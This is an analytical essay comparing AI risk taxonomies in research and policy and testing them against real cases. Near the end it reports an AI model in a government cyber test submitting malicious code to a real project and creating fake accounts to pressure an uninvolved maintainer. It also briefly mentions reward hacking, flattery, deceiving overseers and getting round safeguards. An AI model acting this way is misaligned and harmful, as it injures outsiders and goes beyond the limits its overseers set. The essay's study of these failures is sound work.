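| Loss of control | Rogue AIs (Hendrycks and colleagues) |

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, had also listed large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final version dropped discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess and treated self-improvement as a possible cause of losing control. The resulting list is closer to Hendrycks and colleagues' taxonomy than to Weidinger and colleagues', though two of Hendrycks's four sources of catastrophe do not appear as headings. The Code addresses organisational risk through a duty to maintain a healthy risk culture, and no single signatory can fix the race between companies.

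Specification appears a level lower, in an appendix that lists "model propensities", the tendencies of a model that can give rise to a systemic risk. They include misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, discriminatory bias, a lack of reliable performance, and power-seeking. The Code also defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which covers the control half of DeepMind's assurance category. Developers must also consider a model's tendency to resist having its goals changed, a case that Article 14 leaves out.

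The Code draws on both traditions, though not equally. Its headings come from the misuse and catastrophic-risk schemes, which suit a regulator because they are organised around disasters to prevent. Many of the causes it lists come from alignment research. By 2025 "misalignment" was ordinary vocabulary among the researchers who led the drafting, and the Act had already adopted "alignment with human intent" from Bletchley, so it would be a stretch to trace these causes to DeepMind's 2018 post in particular. The role of robustness has also changed. In the Code, it is mainly required of a developer's safeguards, which should hold up when users try to get round them.

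### What applies now

The articles that most resemble the three-part split do not yet apply to anyone. The 2026 amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delayed the start of most high-risk duties, including Articles 13 to 15, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to let companies have the technical standards before they had to comply.

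The bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and the amendment added new ones, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer of a leading language model must therefore already assess and reduce systemic risks, and following the Code is one voluntary way to show that it does. The maker of a hiring tool has another year before the law requires the tool to be robust.

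The Act doesn't define "robust", so the word's meaning will depend largely on a standard. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, identifies the relevant draft as prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. Golpayegani and colleagues warn that the standards may not use terms in exactly the same way as the Act. They regard several international ISO/IEC standards as strong candidates for adoption in Europe. NIST took its definition of robustness from the same standards bodies, so the American and European meanings could still converge through standards work.

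## The wording of the UK documents and the international reports

The reading list in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (June 2019) includes DeepMind's 2018 post and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". David Leslie wrote the guide at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. According to *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024), a Turing Institute workbook, the institute produced the guide with two government offices as the UK's official guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector. NIST left the DeepMind post and "Concrete Problems" out of its 2021 draft taxonomy and its generative AI profile, so the British guide is a more promising place to look for the three-part split.

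### Safety in the Turing Institute's guide

Leslie did not use the split for headings. The guide divides safety into four technical goals:

- Accuracy: the system gives correct outputs, with extra weight on the errors that cost most.
- Reliability: it behaves as its designers intended.
- Security: attackers can't alter it, lock out its users or read its private data.
- Robustness: it stays accurate and reliable under harsh conditions.

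All four words also appear in the European High-Level Expert Group's requirement on technical robustness and safety, which came out two months earlier.

The second half of the definition of reliability is that a system "adheres to the specifications it was programmed to carry out". Leslie treated this as the same thing as doing what the designers intended, but the gridworld agent that shoves a box into a corner follows its specification without doing what its designers intended, so it meets only half of the definition.

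The guide comes closer to DeepMind's idea in a passage on "misdirected reinforcement learning behaviour". Leslie warned that a system may find a course of action that is best for earning reward "but harmful to people", because its programmers did not foresee the situation and rule it out. This is the part of the specification problem that Amodei and colleagues called negative side effects. The passage leaves out reward hacking, such as the racing boat's endless loops. Leslie also applied the warning only to reinforcement learning, although Amazon's recruiting tool, which did not use it, also had a badly chosen objective.

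The passage is in the guide's section on security and robustness, and the guide's definition of robustness covers "skewed goal-execution by an automated learner". Leslie therefore classed as robustness a problem that DeepMind classed as specification. DeepMind's robustness category also included changes in the data after training, which Leslie discussed instead as a threat to accuracy and reliability.

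Leslie suggested four remedies for misdirected learning: running extensive simulations before release, monitoring the system, making it easier to interpret, and building in ways for people to override it or shut it down. The last three make up most of what DeepMind called assurance.

AI safety research very probably influenced this passage, since Leslie listed the relevant works and the content matches. It is harder to say how much came from DeepMind's split, because the warning about side effects could equally have come from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Leslie's statement that a project's risks depend partly on "the way you are specifying your objective" does point towards DeepMind, because it is much closer to DeepMind's use of "specification" than to the engineering sense of a list of requirements.

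The most practical treatment of specification is in a questionnaire about a project's effects on people, outside the safety chapter. Before building anything, a team has to say what outcome the system will optimise for, and whether that outcome or its "measurable proxy" is a justifiable translation of the project's aim. After training and testing, the team checks whether the model's actual objective still fits those answers. It repeats the assessment once the system is in use. Two and a half years later, Rudner and Toner advised American officials to ask similar questions.

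### Assurance as accountants use it

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government advisory body, began a programme on AI assurance in 2020. It explained the term in an April 2021 blog post, *The need for effective AI assurance*. According to the post, assurance as a service "draws originally from the accounting profession", and other fields such as cybersecurity had since adapted it. The CDEI had reviewed practice in finance, health and safety, and construction. It compared an AI product to a supermarket ready meal. Neither the shop nor the customer can inspect the factory where the meal is made, so both rely on other people's checks.

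The CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published in December, takes its formal definitions from accounting too. An assurance engagement has five elements, which might work as follows for a hiring tool:

1. Three parties. A software company is responsible for the tool, an employer wants to rely on it, and an independent practitioner examines it.
2. A subject that someone can evaluate consistently, such as whether the tool treats men and women alike.
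3. Criteria for judging the subject, such as an agreed measure of bias.
4. Enough relevant and reliable evidence, perhaps the tool's scores for several thousand applicants.
5. A conclusion that the employer can use.

The purpose of AI assurance is what the CDEI called "justified trust". People may trust a bad system or distrust a good one, and either mistake does harm. To avoid both, someone has to find out whether the system deserves trust and explain the evidence to people who may know little about AI.

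DeepMind and the CDEI use the word "assurance" differently. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic tool has a stop button. In DeepMind's sense, the button itself contributes to assurance because it lets people control the tool. For the CDEI, assurance would be an independent engineer's report to the hospital that the button works.

The roadmap supports well the claim that the UK shares the word "assurance" with the three-part split but took the concept from elsewhere. British officials had access to DeepMind's definition, since the Turing guide had referred to it a year before the CDEI began this work. But the CDEI named its source, and the defining parts of its concept (the third party, the agreed criteria, and the conclusion for someone else's use) come from accounting. In this concept, understanding and controlling a system are at most things a practitioner might check.

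The CDEI recognised the specification problem. It warned that a performance test can show only whether a system meets its stated requirements, "not whether those requirements are flawed or unsuitable". It added that most accidents involving software begin with flawed requirements rather than with errors in coding or testing. This resembles Leveson's work, as does the CDEI's next point, that complex systems drift towards danger unless someone keeps monitoring them. A British official could have learned from the roadmap to worry about bad objectives, but the roadmap presented them as a safety engineering problem.

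The CDEI also described how assurance can fail. Companies may commission checks mainly to protect their reputations, or refuse outsiders access to a model. Assurance has failed even in industries with well-developed systems for it. Volkswagen programmed cars to show false emissions figures in tests, and credit rating agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 crisis.

The meaning of assurance barely changed afterwards. The UK government's *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022) still described it as evaluating systems and communicating the results to build justified trust. The government's February 2024 introduction to AI assurance again traced the term to accountancy. In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance, the government turned to the profession itself, with plans for a code of ethics and a skills framework.

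### The white paper and the frontier AI paper

The March 2023 white paper on AI regulation has five principles, and the first is "safety, security and robustness". The OECD's 2019 heading has the same three words in reverse order, and the government acknowledged building on the OECD's principles. The other four concern transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. All of these principles can be explained without DeepMind's influence.

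Seven months later the UK government published a very different text, *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park about the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It explicitly does not represent government policy. It first describes six "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that can make many risks worse, and then sorts the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control.

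| Heading in the 2023 paper | What it covers | Closest earlier scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factor: safe design | Failures in unfamiliar situations, users who get round safeguards, unintended goals | Robustness and specification in the three-part split |
| Risk factor: evaluation | Models nobody can fully interpret, tests that can't cover every case | The understanding half of DeepMind's assurance |
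| Risk factor: tracking use | Misuse and malfunctions after release | Monitoring in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* |
| Risk factor: standards | Few agreed safety practices for AI | Safety engineering |
| Risk factors: incentives and market power | Competition that discourages spending on safety, and a few dominant companies | Structural risks (Zwetsloot and Dafoe), in part |
| Risk: societal harms | False information, lost jobs, bias | Weidinger and colleagues |
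| Risk: misuse | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation | Brundage and colleagues, and malicious use in Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Risk: loss of control | People hand decisions to AI, or AI systems reduce human control | AI race and rogue AIs (Hendrycks and colleagues) |

The UK government's explanation of why safe design is hard matches the three-part split more closely than anything else in these government documents. The government wrote that frontier systems "are not robust" because they often fail in situations unlike their training data. Their safeguards are not robust either, since hostile users get past them with simple tricks, such as telling the model to begin its answer with agreement. This explanation covers both unfamiliar conditions and attacks, as DeepMind's robustness category did, whereas NIST and the EU's AI Act had mostly placed attacks under security.

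The next paragraph uses the term "specification problem" for the unsolved problem of preventing AI systems from pursuing unintended goals. Developers usually can't write complex behaviour directly in code, so they have to teach it indirectly, typically by training the system to score well on a measure derived from people's preferences. The system learns only an approximation of that behaviour. The government added that a technical solution would not settle whose values the system should follow.

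This wording uses "specification" in the AI safety sense, and an ordinary engineering source would not account for it. The term need not have come from DeepMind's post, because many researchers were using it by 2023. The paper's expert reviewers included Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and William Isaac, who co-wrote the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, though they only gave comments. John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, was also a reviewer.

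The paper uses "assurance" in what look like two senses. It says that teaching a system indirectly creates "specification and assurance gaps", where an assurance gap seems to mean that nobody can be sure what the system has learned. DeepMind or a safety engineer might have put it that way. Later, under standards, the government calls for "external assurance" of models and a "mature ecosystem" to provide it, which is the CDEI's language. The UK's assurance policy comes from accounting, but by 2023 its officials had also used the word beside "specification" in a passage that draws on AI safety research.

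The government used robustness and specification to explain why AI systems go wrong, and the three risk headings to describe what might happen as a result. For example, a chatbot's failure to recognise a trick can lead to misuse, and an unintended goal can lead to loss of control. The government listed bias under societal harms, but also observed that biased output is a kind of alignment problem, since the developers did not intend it. As in the EU's later code for general-purpose models, the ideas from AI safety research appear one level below the headings.

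On 27 October 2023 the government also published a paper on safety processes for AI companies. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 170 safety measures from it, more than from any of their 12 other documents except NIST's generative AI profile. The British paper only implied which risks its measures addressed, so a company could follow a recommendation without knowing exactly which failure it was meant to prevent. Saeri and colleagues also found that the 13 documents use terms such as "red teaming" for different activities and assign the work to different people. The use of "assurance" varies in the same way even within a single government.

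### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

Governments at Bletchley agreed to support a scientific review, which became the International AI Safety Report. In the interim version of May 2024, its writers kept the heading "cross-cutting risk factors" but reorganised the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Both full editions have kept these categories.

| Category | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
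|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | Much the same, with crime in a heading |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, unequal access to AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

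The first two categories correspond closely to misuse and accidents. That division was already common when Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised it in 2019, so the categories need not have a single source. Loss of control had its own heading in 2023 and fits less well under malfunctions. A system that deceives its overseers to keep running may be working very well, and the remedies have little in common with those for a chatbot that gets a date wrong. DeepMind's 2025 scheme classes the first problem as misalignment and the second as a mistake.

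The "systemic" category in the 2025 edition differs from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's "structural" category, despite the similar name. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to know what pushes people towards dangerous decisions, as commercial pressure did in the Uber crash. Most of the systemic risks are effects of AI on society, such as lost jobs, higher energy use and less privacy, which makes the category closer to Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy of harms. The report discusses competition between developers mainly as an obstacle to managing risk, and does not list it in any of its three risk categories.

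None of the three headings comes from the three-part split. The 2025 edition brings up specification further down, where it gives badly specified goals as one reason a system might escape control.

The 2026 edition has a shorter list mainly because it focuses on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The absence of privacy, copyright and the environment reflects this narrower scope, not a judgement that they matter less. The new heading on human autonomy covers over-reliance on AI, among other things, so it now includes cases such as a tired doctor accepting a machine's mistake. This heading is under systemic risks, separate from the risk of unreliable tools.

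### Specification and robustness in the Singapore Consensus

The wording of the three-part split is much more prominent in a companion project about research. In April 2025 scientists, companies and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety work, and a second meeting followed in May 2026. Casper and Mindermann were among the lead writers of the result, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. One of them works at the UK's AI Security Institute.

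The 2025 edition had three areas of research: assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. In 2026 the group added societal resilience, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The area on development begins with specification and discusses robustness throughout the rest. The writers called this arrangement a "classic safety engineering framework" and described specification, validation, verification and assurance as central concepts in systems engineering. They did not credit the arrangement to DeepMind.

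| Term | DeepMind's three-part split | 2026 Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Conveying to a system what its designers want | Defining the behaviour that people want |
| Robustness | Staying within safe limits in unfamiliar or hostile conditions | Continuing to behave as intended with unfamiliar or hostile inputs |
| Assurance | Understanding and controlling a running system | The whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended |
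| Control | Part of assurance | A separate area: monitoring a finished system and intervening |

The meaning of robustness has hardly changed. Assurance has grown from one of the three parts of DeepMind's taxonomy into a process that includes specification, design and testing, but it no longer includes control. This is closer to the safety engineer's meaning than to DeepMind's, though it doesn't require a third party, as the accountant's meaning does. Casper, Mindermann and their co-authors warned that different writers define these terms in incompatible ways, and said their own definitions applied only to their text.

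The definition of specification comes from engineering, but the discussion under it draws largely on AI safety research. It distinguishes the "literal specification" from the user's "true intent" and gives reward hacking as an example. In one case a system wrote "let's hack" and then found solutions that passed its programming tests without solving the problems. The discussion also covers chatbots that learn to flatter because their training rewards answers people approve of, and links such behaviour to psychosis and suicide among users. Researchers could cite harm to people by 2026, whereas in 2018 they mostly had to illustrate specification problems with games.

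Robustness also remained unsolved. In one competition, attackers found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial systems, although developers had made such attacks considerably harder.

The writers rearranged all this for officials. A summary for policymakers sorts the same research into seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical security
- child safety and image-based abuse
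- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- models that anyone can download
- loss of control

The headings don't include specification or robustness. Research on specification comes under mental health, as a way to prevent and measure flattery. Work on resisting attacks comes under several headings, depending on what an attacker might do. Unusually, the same group wrote for both audiences at once, so the writers knew both terms. They seem to have judged that an official needs to know which harm a piece of research might prevent.

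A companion report on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human help, brings back something like DeepMind's assurance category. Four of the report's ten principles concern operation and monitoring: runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. They cover understanding a running system and being able to stop it. "Runtime assurance" is also an established term in aviation, where it means a monitor that hands control to a simpler, safer system when the main one behaves incorrectly.

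### From safety to security

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced plans for an AI Safety Institute in October 2023, as the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* recorded the following day. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also created a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse.

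The OECD's principles and the white paper list "security" and "safety" as separate properties. The institute's research agenda of May 2025 is broader than its new name suggests if "security" is read in that sense, as mainly concerning attackers. The agenda covers cyberattacks, dangerous science and crime, as well as AI systems that act autonomously, their influence on people, and society's ability to cope. It also includes research on alignment, on controlling systems that might resist oversight, and on safeguards that hold up under attack. These last three subjects correspond fairly closely to specification, the control half of DeepMind's assurance, and robustness, respectively.

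The institute kept more of the AI safety agenda than its change of name suggests. In July 2025, five months after dropping "safety" from its name, it announced the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The institute cut back more on bias, which the government had listed among the societal harms in 2023, than on safety.

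## What each taxonomy highlighted and what it hid

Three groups of researchers have counted the risks that AI taxonomies, policies and research papers mention. Their counts give a rough idea of what the field tends to notice and overlook. They don't measure whether a category helps anyone understand a failure, and the best way to find that out is to try sorting real cases.

### Counting risks

Slattery and colleagues made the broadest review. They looked for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks, excluding those about a single sector or kind of risk. Their search found 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened 7,945 of them with software that learned from their choices, and the group kept 43 documents. They added another 31 that experts recommended. The researchers extracted each document's categories as its writers had presented them, then one person coded each risk.

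"The AI Risk Repository" sorted risks by harm, starting with the 2022 version of Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy and adding headings for risks that didn't fit. The most common of these were failures of the AI system itself, security vulnerabilities, and competition or other failures of governance. They show fairly directly what the 2022 taxonomy had left out, and they include much of what DeepMind and CSET had put under robustness, specification and assurance.

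The finished scheme has 24 kinds of risk. The table gives the share of the documents that mention some of them.

| Kind of risk | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% |
| Loss of privacy | 56% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 49% |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 33% |
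| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 30% |
| Governance failure | 27% |
| Competition between developers or states | 21% |
| Worse performance for some groups of people | 16% |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 7% |
| Welfare and rights of AI systems | 3% |

A typical document covers eight of the 24 kinds of risk, and the fullest covers 20. About 62% of the risks arise after deployment, and only 13% before it.

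Government and company lists differ in more than length. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* compared eight government policies, from the EU, the United States and China, with 16 policies from nine AI developers. The company documents were acceptable-use policies and similar terms, which tell customers what they may not do with a model. The paper's 314 categories came from a line-by-line reading of all 24 documents.

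Every company prohibited harassment, violations of privacy and other crimes. The team grouped the company policies into 13 sets, only six of which dealt specifically with AI that operates unsafely without a person in charge. None of the 13 mentioned harm to workers, although President Biden had warned against using AI to make jobs worse or to monitor workers unduly in his 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Prohibitions on "subverting state authority" appeared mainly in Chinese policies and regulations. The researchers regard some of these prohibitions as censorship and caution that a longer list is not always better.

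They also found that companies prohibit more kinds of risk than governments do. By their count, the AI Act has binding requirements for only seven of the 45 mid-level categories in their scheme, or 23 if its non-binding recitals and the EU's data protection law are included. They conclude that governments could ask for more without adding to the burden on some companies. I doubt that the comparison supports this, because company policies and government rules bind different people. A developer can forbid its customers to commit fraud by adding a line to its terms of use, whereas the AI Act places duties on the developer itself.

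In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight types of risk that build on the three-part split in DeepMind's 2018 post. Some papers fall under more than one type. The last column of the table shows roughly where each type would go in the original split.

| Type of risk | Papers | Place in the three-part split |
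|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers in data | 110 | Robustness |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | Assurance |
| System misspecification | 66 | Specification, in part |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | Assurance and specification |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 | Robustness |
| Adversarial attack | 49 | Robustness |
| Changing conditions | 47 | Robustness |
| Undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction | 20 | Specification and assurance |

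More than half of these entries belong under robustness. The figures for specification are harder to interpret because the term now has other meanings. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's two leading examples of work on misspecification are about deleting data from a trained model and retraining it quickly. They put agents whose goals conflict with human preferences under "lack of control enforcement", although DeepMind would have called this a specification problem.

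Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mainly conclude that AI safety research is much broader than work on existential risk, and continues older traditions of engineering safety. The papers they reviewed support this for peer-reviewed work up to November 2023, when their search ended. They acknowledge that the review left out online forums and most preprints, where researchers discuss existential risk more. Only seven of the reviewed papers tested systems in the real world.

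### What counting mentions cannot show

None of these counts measures how likely or serious a risk is. Slattery and colleagues say so, and they also did not record how risks interact. The welfare of AI systems appears in 3% of their documents, but that figure does not show how much attention the subject deserves.

The documents also aren't independent. Weidinger and colleagues wrote three of the 74, and two of those present versions of the same taxonomy. The *AIR 2024* study is itself among the 74. A risk can therefore look widely recognised because one group published often, or because later writers started from an earlier list.

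The number of categories in a taxonomy depends partly on how finely it divides risks. *AIR 2024* has 72 categories for privacy because it combines each way of violating privacy with each type of sensitive data. It does much the same with discrimination, which adds another 60. Together these make up about 42% of its 314 categories, but they don't necessarily account for 42% of the danger.

A study's findings also depend on which documents it includes. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers on AI that contained forms of "safe", "robust" or "align", which made work on robustness more likely to be included. They excluded papers about narrow applications, which probably removed some of the research on how people use AI in particular workplaces. *AIR 2024* excluded companies' policies on when to hold back a dangerous model, which probably contain most of what companies say about losing control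 of AI.

The counts provide little information about the early taxonomies, because the 74 documents Slattery and colleagues reviewed do not include "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", DeepMind's post, or the papers by Brundage and colleagues and by Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

### A false face match

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. State police had run a blurry still from the shop's security video through a face recognition program, which returned Williams's driving licence photograph as a possible match. The printout carried a warning that the match was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. A security contractor who had seen the video, but not the theft, then picked Williams out of a set of photographs. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped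 the case.

The three-part split covers some of this. The program had to work from a poor image, which is a robustness problem, and nobody checked its suggestion properly, which is an assurance problem in the broad sense used in CSET's paper on accidents. But the program found similar faces, which is roughly what its designers wanted. If the thief's photograph isn't in the database, the most similar face will belong to somebody else.

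The split has no obvious place for two other parts of the case. The first is that Williams is Black, and NIST had reported a month before his arrest that many face recognition programs produced more false matches for Black people than for white people. The second is whether police should use such a program at all.

In a scheme of accidents, misuse and structural risks, the arrest would probably count as an accident, since nobody set out to arrest the wrong man. That seems too lenient on officers who had a written warning in front of them. Such negligence is easy to overlook in a scheme that offers only accident and misuse.

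NIST's characteristics cover the case better. It involves harmful bias, validity and reliability, and accountability, which are all on the list. But these are mostly qualities of a system, and even a very fair and accurate program will sometimes suggest the wrong person. The police then need a procedure for discovering the mistake.

The AI Act has the most specific rule, which bars police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the basis of this kind of face match. The rule is among the delayed high-risk duties, so it doesn't apply until December 2027. It may also have a gap, because police in a case like Williams's could argue that they relied on the contractor's choice as well as on the program. Detroit addressed this in a 2024 settlement by agreeing that officers would not hold a photo line-up based on a face match alone.

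### The Uber crash

The engineers who turned off the Uber car's emergency braking were relying on the operator behind the wheel. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board's findings that the operator looked at a personal phone on and off throughout the trip, and that managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards and correct it but "rarely did so". The board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and the company's poor oversight and safety culture as contributing factors, although Raji and Dobbe say it declared the company's "inadequate safety culture" to be the official cause.

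Raji and Dobbe note that the Uber self-driving car crash looks similar at first glance to DeepMind's "absent supervisor" gridworld, which was designed around the worry that an agent will behave worse when nobody is watching. The comparison shows how a category can mislead, because the Uber car didn't behave differently when the operator looked away. The operators needed watching, and the company had a way to do it but seldom used it.

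Assurance is still the closest of the three categories, but someone who considered only assurance might try to fix the problem with a better alarm for the operator. An alarm would have helped, but it would not have made managers review the recordings or removed the commercial pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structural.

The car was not "safe", one of the characteristics on NIST's list, but the list does not point to the reason. That is covered in the governance part of the framework, where NIST asks organisations to develop a safety-first mindset. A company that used only the list of characteristics would miss it. The AI Act mostly leaves cars to separate laws on vehicle safety, so its requirements for high-risk systems would not have applied directly even if the crash had happened in Europe.

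The car was also still being tested, and only 13% of the risks in Slattery and colleagues' collection arise at that stage. Someone using a checklist of dangers from finished products could easily have overlooked the dangers of a test drive on a public road.

### An attack during a government test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that in July 2026, during one of its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The model then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting the code.

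Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives figures from AISI's first report. AISI reviewed 122 runs of one exercise and found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations, spread across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The project did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

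Specification fits this case well. The institute wanted the model to solve an exercise within certain limits, and the model broke those limits while pursuing it. AISI calls this a failure of alignment, meaning that the model didn't "reliably [act] as intended", which includes respecting limits. There was also an assurance problem, since the institute's staff didn't stop the attack as it happened.

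Neither "accident" nor "misuse" fits this case well. It was an accident for the institute, but the maintainer faced what looked like a deliberate attack with false identities, even though no person had meant to harm the maintainer. DeepMind's 2025 scheme would distinguish a mistake from misalignment by what the model knew. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. These results make an innocent mistake less likely, although the model's answers may not reflect what guided its actions.

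NIST's characteristics are least helpful in this case. "Secure and resilient" is mainly about protecting a system from attackers, but here the system was the attacker. The model may also have been quite reliable, meaning good at its task.

For a model offered in the EU, the general-purpose rules come closer to covering this incident. The Code of Practice covers cyber offence and loss of control, and asks developers to consider the model tendencies that might lead to them. But the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a failed attack may not qualify. This incident is a good reason to collect the near-miss reports that CSET called for in 2021.

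The table sets out how the schemes deal with the three cases.

| Scheme | False face match | Uber crash | Attack during AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-part split | Named: poor image, unchecked result. Missed: unequal error rates, whether to use the program | Named: failed oversight. Missed: managers, commercial pressure | Named: gap between the task and the institute's intentions. Missed: the institute's choice of test conditions |
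| Accidents, misuse and structure | Misfiled: negligence becomes an accident | Named: commercial pressure, as structural | Misfiled: an accident for the institute, an attack for the maintainer |
| NIST's characteristics | Named: bias, reliability, accountability. Missed: police procedure | Named: lack of safety. Missed: company culture, covered elsewhere in the framework | Missed: a capable system acting against its users' intentions |
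| AI Act | Named: reliance on a match alone | Mostly left to vehicle law | Named in the Code: cyber offence, loss of control. Possibly missed: an attempt without harm |

### Whose intentions count

Raji and Dobbe mainly criticize AI safety researchers for judging a system by what its designer intended. They directed this criticism at "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and used real cases to work through three of its five problems. The criticism applies just as well to the three-part split, which defines specification by what designers want.

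A system can do what its designer wants and still harm other people. Netflix once released customers' viewing records for a public contest that improved its film recommendations, and a subscriber sued over the loss of privacy. Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have made concessions without a law that protected video records. They also describe harms that occur before a system does anything, such as collecting millions of faces to train face recognition, or paying people badly to label disturbing material. "Concrete Problems" discusses side effects mainly as consequences of what a system does.

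One reply is that engineers need some standard to work to, and that a company that can't make a system do what the company wants can't make it respect anyone else's wishes either.

I find this convincing as a reason to do the research, but much less so as a way to judge a product, because the designer's standard protects outsiders only as far as the people in charge care about them. In the AISI case, it protected the maintainer because the institute did not want its tests to harm strangers. It gave Williams little protection because the program's designers and the police both wanted a tool that suggests suspects.

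Raji and Dobbe also argue that real failures are rarely mainly technical. They cite a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which the driver could have taken over from the car's autopilot but relied on it too much. Another example is a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the developers from using patient records, so they used medical guidelines and journal articles. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines after a new drug worked for patients with a certain mutation, but Watson's advice didn't change because the evidence included only four lung cancer patients.

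The Watson case fits "Concrete Problems" reasonably well as a failure of scalable oversight, with written guidelines used in place of experience that was hard to obtain. Raji and Dobbe add that some tasks don't suit machine learning in the first place. A list of research problems has no category for systems that should not be built, because each item is a problem to solve. The AI Act includes such a category in its list of prohibited practices.

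Their broader claim rests on a handful of cases chosen to illustrate it, and two are crashes examined by a board whose job includes looking for faults in organisations. The AISI incident is also a partial counterexample. People set up the test badly, but the model still chose an attack they hadn't asked for. A purely organisational account would explain why nobody stopped the model but not why it attacked.

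*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) has since extended the argument to government reports. It responds to the International AI Safety Report from the perspective of system safety, the tradition in which Leveson works.

### Misuse, organisations and competition

The three-part split leaves out misuse, badly run companies and competition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's criticism of dividing risks into accidents and misuse applies more strongly to this split, because that division at least covered misuse.

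The usual reply is that these problems are for other people to solve. A researcher who studies neural networks can't do much about competition between companies, and including it would make a scheme less useful for planning research. Robustness does cover some misuse, such as a user tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards. Leaving out competition is also common, since only 21% of the documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed mention it.

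But a widely shared gap is worse than an unusual one, because nobody else is covering it. The company policies in *AIR 2024*, for example, list many things that customers must not do but say little about how the company itself should behave, since that isn't what a usage policy is for. When such a list is read beside a technical one, most risks seem to come from bad customers or faulty models, and neither list would include Uber's managers.

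Adding a category for structural risks only partly fixes this because, as Rohin Shah pointed out, the label can suggest that no one in particular is at fault. Even without that label, Arizona prosecutors chose not to charge Uber and charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Good properties that conflict

The good properties in lists like NIST's often compete in practice, although the lists can give the impression that a system may have them all at once. When Uber's engineers turned off emergency braking, they chose smooth, predictable driving over a last defence against a collision, and either could count as making the car more trustworthy.

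Face recognition has a similar conflict. To find out whether a program makes more mistakes with Black people's faces, testers need many photographs labelled by race. Collecting these photographs helps to manage bias but makes privacy harder to protect.

NIST acknowledges in the AI RMF that trade-offs between the characteristics are common, and gives the example of privacy techniques that reduce accuracy when there is little data. It leaves the choice to each organisation because the right balance depends on the setting. That is a fair answer to the charge of hiding conflicts, but the organisation that makes the choice often gains from it, as Uber did from a smoother ride. The three-part split avoids such conflicts mainly by leaving out most of the properties that would cause them.

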